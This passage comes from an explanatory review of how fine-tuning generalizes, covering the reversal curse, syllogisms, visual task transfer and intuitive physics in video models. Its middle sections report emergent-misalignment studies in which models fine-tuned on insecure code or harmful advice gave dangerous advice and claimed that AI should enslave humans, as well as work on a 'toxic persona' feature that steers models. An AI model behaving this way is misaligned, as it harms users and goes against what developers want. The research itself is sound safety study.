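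Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could have recalled their training examples and worked out the city only when asked. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of the original GPT-3.5 and asked for an answer without written reasoning. It essentially failed to identify the cities, and did little better with 200 examples than with 10. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably inferred the city during training.

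The link between "City 50337" and Paris was new, but the models already had information about where Paris is and what people eat there. Training may have made their representation of the new name more like that of Paris, because this would give the right distances. The rest of their information about Paris would then apply to the new name too. If so, fine-tuning can transfer widely when the hidden fact matches a concept the model already has, but it may transfer much less when the model has no such concept.

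The models did poorly when the training data gave them no name to associate with the hidden fact. In that task, each example used one of two functions without indicating which, and the models identified the pair only somewhat more often than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues tried with both.

### Facts that work in one direction

Fine-tuned models can also fail at much simpler inferences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings each of facts about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first. The table shows how often the model could complete a fact in each direction.

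| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training with the name first, the model was given a description and was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name from the data. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts in both orders.

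GPT-4 could reverse a fact that was in its prompt, so the failure is not a lack of logic. It more likely comes from training, which teaches a language model to predict later words from earlier ones. An example with the name first therefore makes the description more likely after the name, but does not directly change what the model predicts after the description.

The questions about the unnamed cities avoided this problem because they started from the name, as the training examples did. The function task is harder to reconcile with the reversal curse, since the models could calculate a function's input from its output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models could do this because the functions were simple ones they already knew how to invert. The models had no such prior knowledge to link an invented director to an invented film. But they could also give the meaningless name that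 belonged to a function, and the suggested explanation accounts for that less well.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a similar gap for syllogisms. Models did better than chance after fine-tuning on the premises, but much better with the premises in the prompt. The small success after fine-tuning may have come from a shortcut. Training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" might make "All X include Z" more probable because the words are associated, and this would give wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism. Results improved when the training data also included inferences the model had drawn from its prompt.

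Reasoning before answering also helps, but it does not remove the reversal curse. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used RL to teach it to recall and combine them in writing. On syllogisms, the trained model did about as well as a model with all the facts in its prompt. Unlike the benefit of adding inferences to the training data, this benefit carried over to a second set of facts not used in the RL stage.

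When answering required reversing a fact, the reasoning model did better than chance but much worse than a model with the facts in its prompt. It had learned to list possible names and recall each one's description until it found a match. This method uses the facts in the direction the model learned them, but it often failed because the model was unreliable at checking matches.

### Insecure code and harmful advice

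Fine-tuning can also transfer more than anyone intended. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new programming tasks, the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

Its answers to unrelated questions changed too, and included a suggestion that a bored user try old medicines and a claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 percent of its answers were harmful, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behavior that goes against what users and developers want.

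Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The insecure code was the same whether or not the user had asked for it, so the broad change must have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

One explanation is that the general change is easier to learn than the narrow one. A model could learn to add security flaws only when someone asks for code, or it could learn to act like someone who wants to harm the user, which would produce insecure code in one conversation and dangerous advice in another. Pre-training data includes many stories and arguments involving malicious people, so the model may already represent such a character. If so, strengthening that representation would lower the loss on every training example, whereas learning the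 narrow rule would also require the model to keep the change from affecting other conversations. Training similarly favoured the rule that needed smaller weights in the linear task studied by Puli and colleagues.

If this is right, a model should seldom find the narrow solution on its own. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with 29 different learning-rate schedules. They found no run that fitted the training data equally well but behaved meaningfully better on other questions. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same region of possible weights, so a narrow solution could still exist elsewhere. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' earlier finding that the general solution was more efficient and more stable than the narrow one.

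### Malicious characters from pre-training

The explanation also works only if the model represented malicious characters before fine-tuning. Researchers look for such representations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature found in GPT-4o before any fine-tuning. The pre-training documents that activated it most strongly were quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially activating the feature made the model misaligned.

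Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar experiments with four openly available models. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and fine-tuned comparison models on good advice. They then looked for features that were more active in the harmful models and strengthened them one at a time in the comparison models. If h is the model's activity at one layer and d is the direction of a feature, this changes h to

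h + αd

where α sets the strength. The table gives the highest share of harmful but coherent answers that each method produced.

| Model | Fine-tuning on harmful advice | Strengthening one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

A single feature could therefore have about as much effect as fine-tuning, but only a fifth of the selected features had any such effect, and randomly chosen features had almost none. Weakening some of the effective features in the harmful models reduced harmful answers to about 1 percent.

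Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pre-training to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. Their method only measures changes in existing features, so it can't rule out that fine-tuning also creates new ones.

They also searched a million web pages for text that activated the effective features, and found many descriptions of villains and of people dominating others. Fine-tuning on these pages mostly made the models incoherent. Training on questions and answers that another language model wrote from the same material raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 10.4 percent. In the same model with the same settings, the rate was 4.0 percent when the questions and answers were based on random web pages. So the content mattered, but so did either the question-and-answer format or some property of text written by a language model.

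Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that the format matters more. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The answers that readers had rated lowest made the models broadly misaligned, and the highest-rated answers did too, though to a lesser extent. A malicious character can hardly explain why good answers had this effect. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the models' earlier safety training, which would be forgetting rather than transfer.

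### Changing what the model saw in pre-training

A more direct test is to change the pre-training data. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did this with a small language model and an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable kinds of answer. They labelled one kind "aligned" and the other "misaligned", although neither was harmful. After pre-training, they taught the model to give aligned answers everywhere, then fine-tuned it to give misaligned answers to one task in one domain. They measured how far the change spread to the same task in other domains.

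| Share of misaligned answers in pre-training | Spread for the easiest task | Spread for the hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 15–18% | about 7% |
| 100% | 15–18% | about 15% |

More exposure during pre-training roughly doubled the spread for the hardest task but made little difference for the easiest. This partly supports the idea that fine-tuning transfers more when pre-training has prepared the model for it. Even the lower level of exposure was substantial and may have been enough for the model to learn the misaligned answers to the easiest task.

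In the same study, larger language models fine-tuned on harmful answers showed unusually broad transfer, but the harmful behavior carried over more readily to new topics than to new tasks. A model trained to give bad medical advice also tended to give bad financial advice, but it was less likely to write a misleading summary.

Some of the effects are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but that this depended largely on differences in answer length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. The models had apparently learned an ordinary shortcut, using answer length as a cue for how to behave.

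Emergent misalignment shows that a narrow set of examples can change a model's general behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that fine-tuning can teach general knowledge, because the insecure code in the training data contained no information about medicine or how AI might treat humans. The fine-tuning changed which of its existing patterns of behaviour the model followed.

### A map of gains and losses

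Sachdeva and colleagues found that training on one visual task can help or harm performance on others. They ran experiments with 13 tasks on three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL (3, 7 and 32 billion weights) and measured the size of each effect.

A gain of three points means more when a model is already nearly perfect, so they divided each change in accuracy by the room for improvement:

(accuracy after − accuracy before) / (100 − accuracy before)

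A rise from 90 to 93 percent gives 0.3, and a rise from 40 to 50 percent gives only 0.17. The measure can't exceed 1, but it can drop well below −1. A fall from 98 to 90 percent, for example, gives −4. Sachdeva and colleagues therefore analysed gains and losses separately.

Average gains increased with model size, while losses showed no consistent trend. Some tasks formed groups in which training on any one task helped all the others. In the two smaller models, the largest of these groups had three or four tasks. In the largest model, one had nine, including counting, judging depth and solving jigsaws. But the largest model also had a group of four tasks, including locating objects, in which training on any one harmed all the others.

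Low-level tasks, such as judging which of two points is closer to the camera, helped other tasks the most on average. So training on spatial judgments can help elsewhere, even though the tower models failed. On two tasks, jigsaws and locating objects, the 7-billion-weight model did better after training on a mixture of other helpful tasks than after training on the task itself. Sachdeva and colleagues call this result preliminary.

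Some of the gains may come from practice with multiple-choice questions, since most of the tests used that format. This can't be the whole explanation, because such practice would not make training on one task hurt performance on another. The effects were much smaller on questions about videos, where training on pictures closed at most 14 percent of the remaining gap and sometimes widened it.

None of these tests shows directly whether fine-tuning taught the models new visual skills. All three models trained on the same fine-tuning tasks, but the larger ones improved more, which suggests that fine-tuning helped them use what they had already learned. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn more from the same examples.

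### Physics learned by predicting videos

A model can learn some physics without any training on physics questions. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. V-JEPA predicts its own internal representation of the hidden part rather than the pixels, which lets it ignore unpredictable details.

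Garrido and colleagues borrowed their test from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events they do not expect. The network receives two nearly identical videos, one of which is physically impossible. In one impossible video, a ball rolls behind a screen and does not come out the other side. At each moment, the network predicts its representation of the next part of the video, and its "surprise" is the distance between this prediction and the actual representation. The network passes if its surprise is greater for the impossible video.

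V-JEPA scored 98 percent on one set of videos, IntPhys, but only 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel. Guessing would score 50 percent. V-JEPA had not trained on any of the three sets. The next table compares the results for a smaller version of V-JEPA with the average for networks with random weights.

| Principle (set of videos) | Random weights | V-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Objects need support (GRASP) | 58% | 98% |
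| Hidden objects still exist (IntPhys) | 51% | 86% |
| Objects keep their shape (IntPhys) | 52% | 84% |
| Unsupported objects fall (GRASP) | 55% | 75% |
| Hidden objects still exist (InfLevel) | 53% | 72% |
| Moving objects keep moving (GRASP) | 54% | 62% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than random networks on collisions, or on the principle that solid objects can't pass through each other. It also failed to detect violations of gravity in InfLevel, though it did detect them in GRASP. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it had seen too few interactions between objects, or that its clips of three to four seconds were too short. The scores may also be somewhat high, because for each principle they used whichever length of video input gave the best score. They did the same for the other models they tested.

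The variety of the training videos mattered more than their number. A network trained only on clips of people handling objects scored close to chance, while one trained on instructional videos, such as cooking lessons, did best. A network trained on 128 hours of instructional video, repeated many times, still scored above 70 percent on every principle tested in that experiment.

V-JEPA learned these regularities during pre-training, and Garrido and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning. Their result is evidence about what broad prediction can teach, but only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues also learned by prediction, but only on orbit data. Ordinary videos show many kinds of objects in many situations, so a cue that works in only one situation is less useful.

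Detecting an impossible event is also less than having a theory of physics. The test only measures whether the network can recognize an unexpected event. The network's predictions can't account for actions, so it can't work out, for example, what would happen if someone removed a block.

### General models without special training

Garrido and colleagues gave the same pairs of videos to two general models, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which video was impossible. Both did only slightly better than networks with random weights. The comparison is uneven because the general models had to answer in words, while V-JEPA only had to produce a larger prediction error for the impossible video. A general model might detect the violation and still choose the wrong video.

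Both models also date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. General models have since become much better at some causal problems, as GPT-6's scores on CausalDS show. But those problems involve analysing data, and a model could do well on them without being able to follow moving objects in a video.
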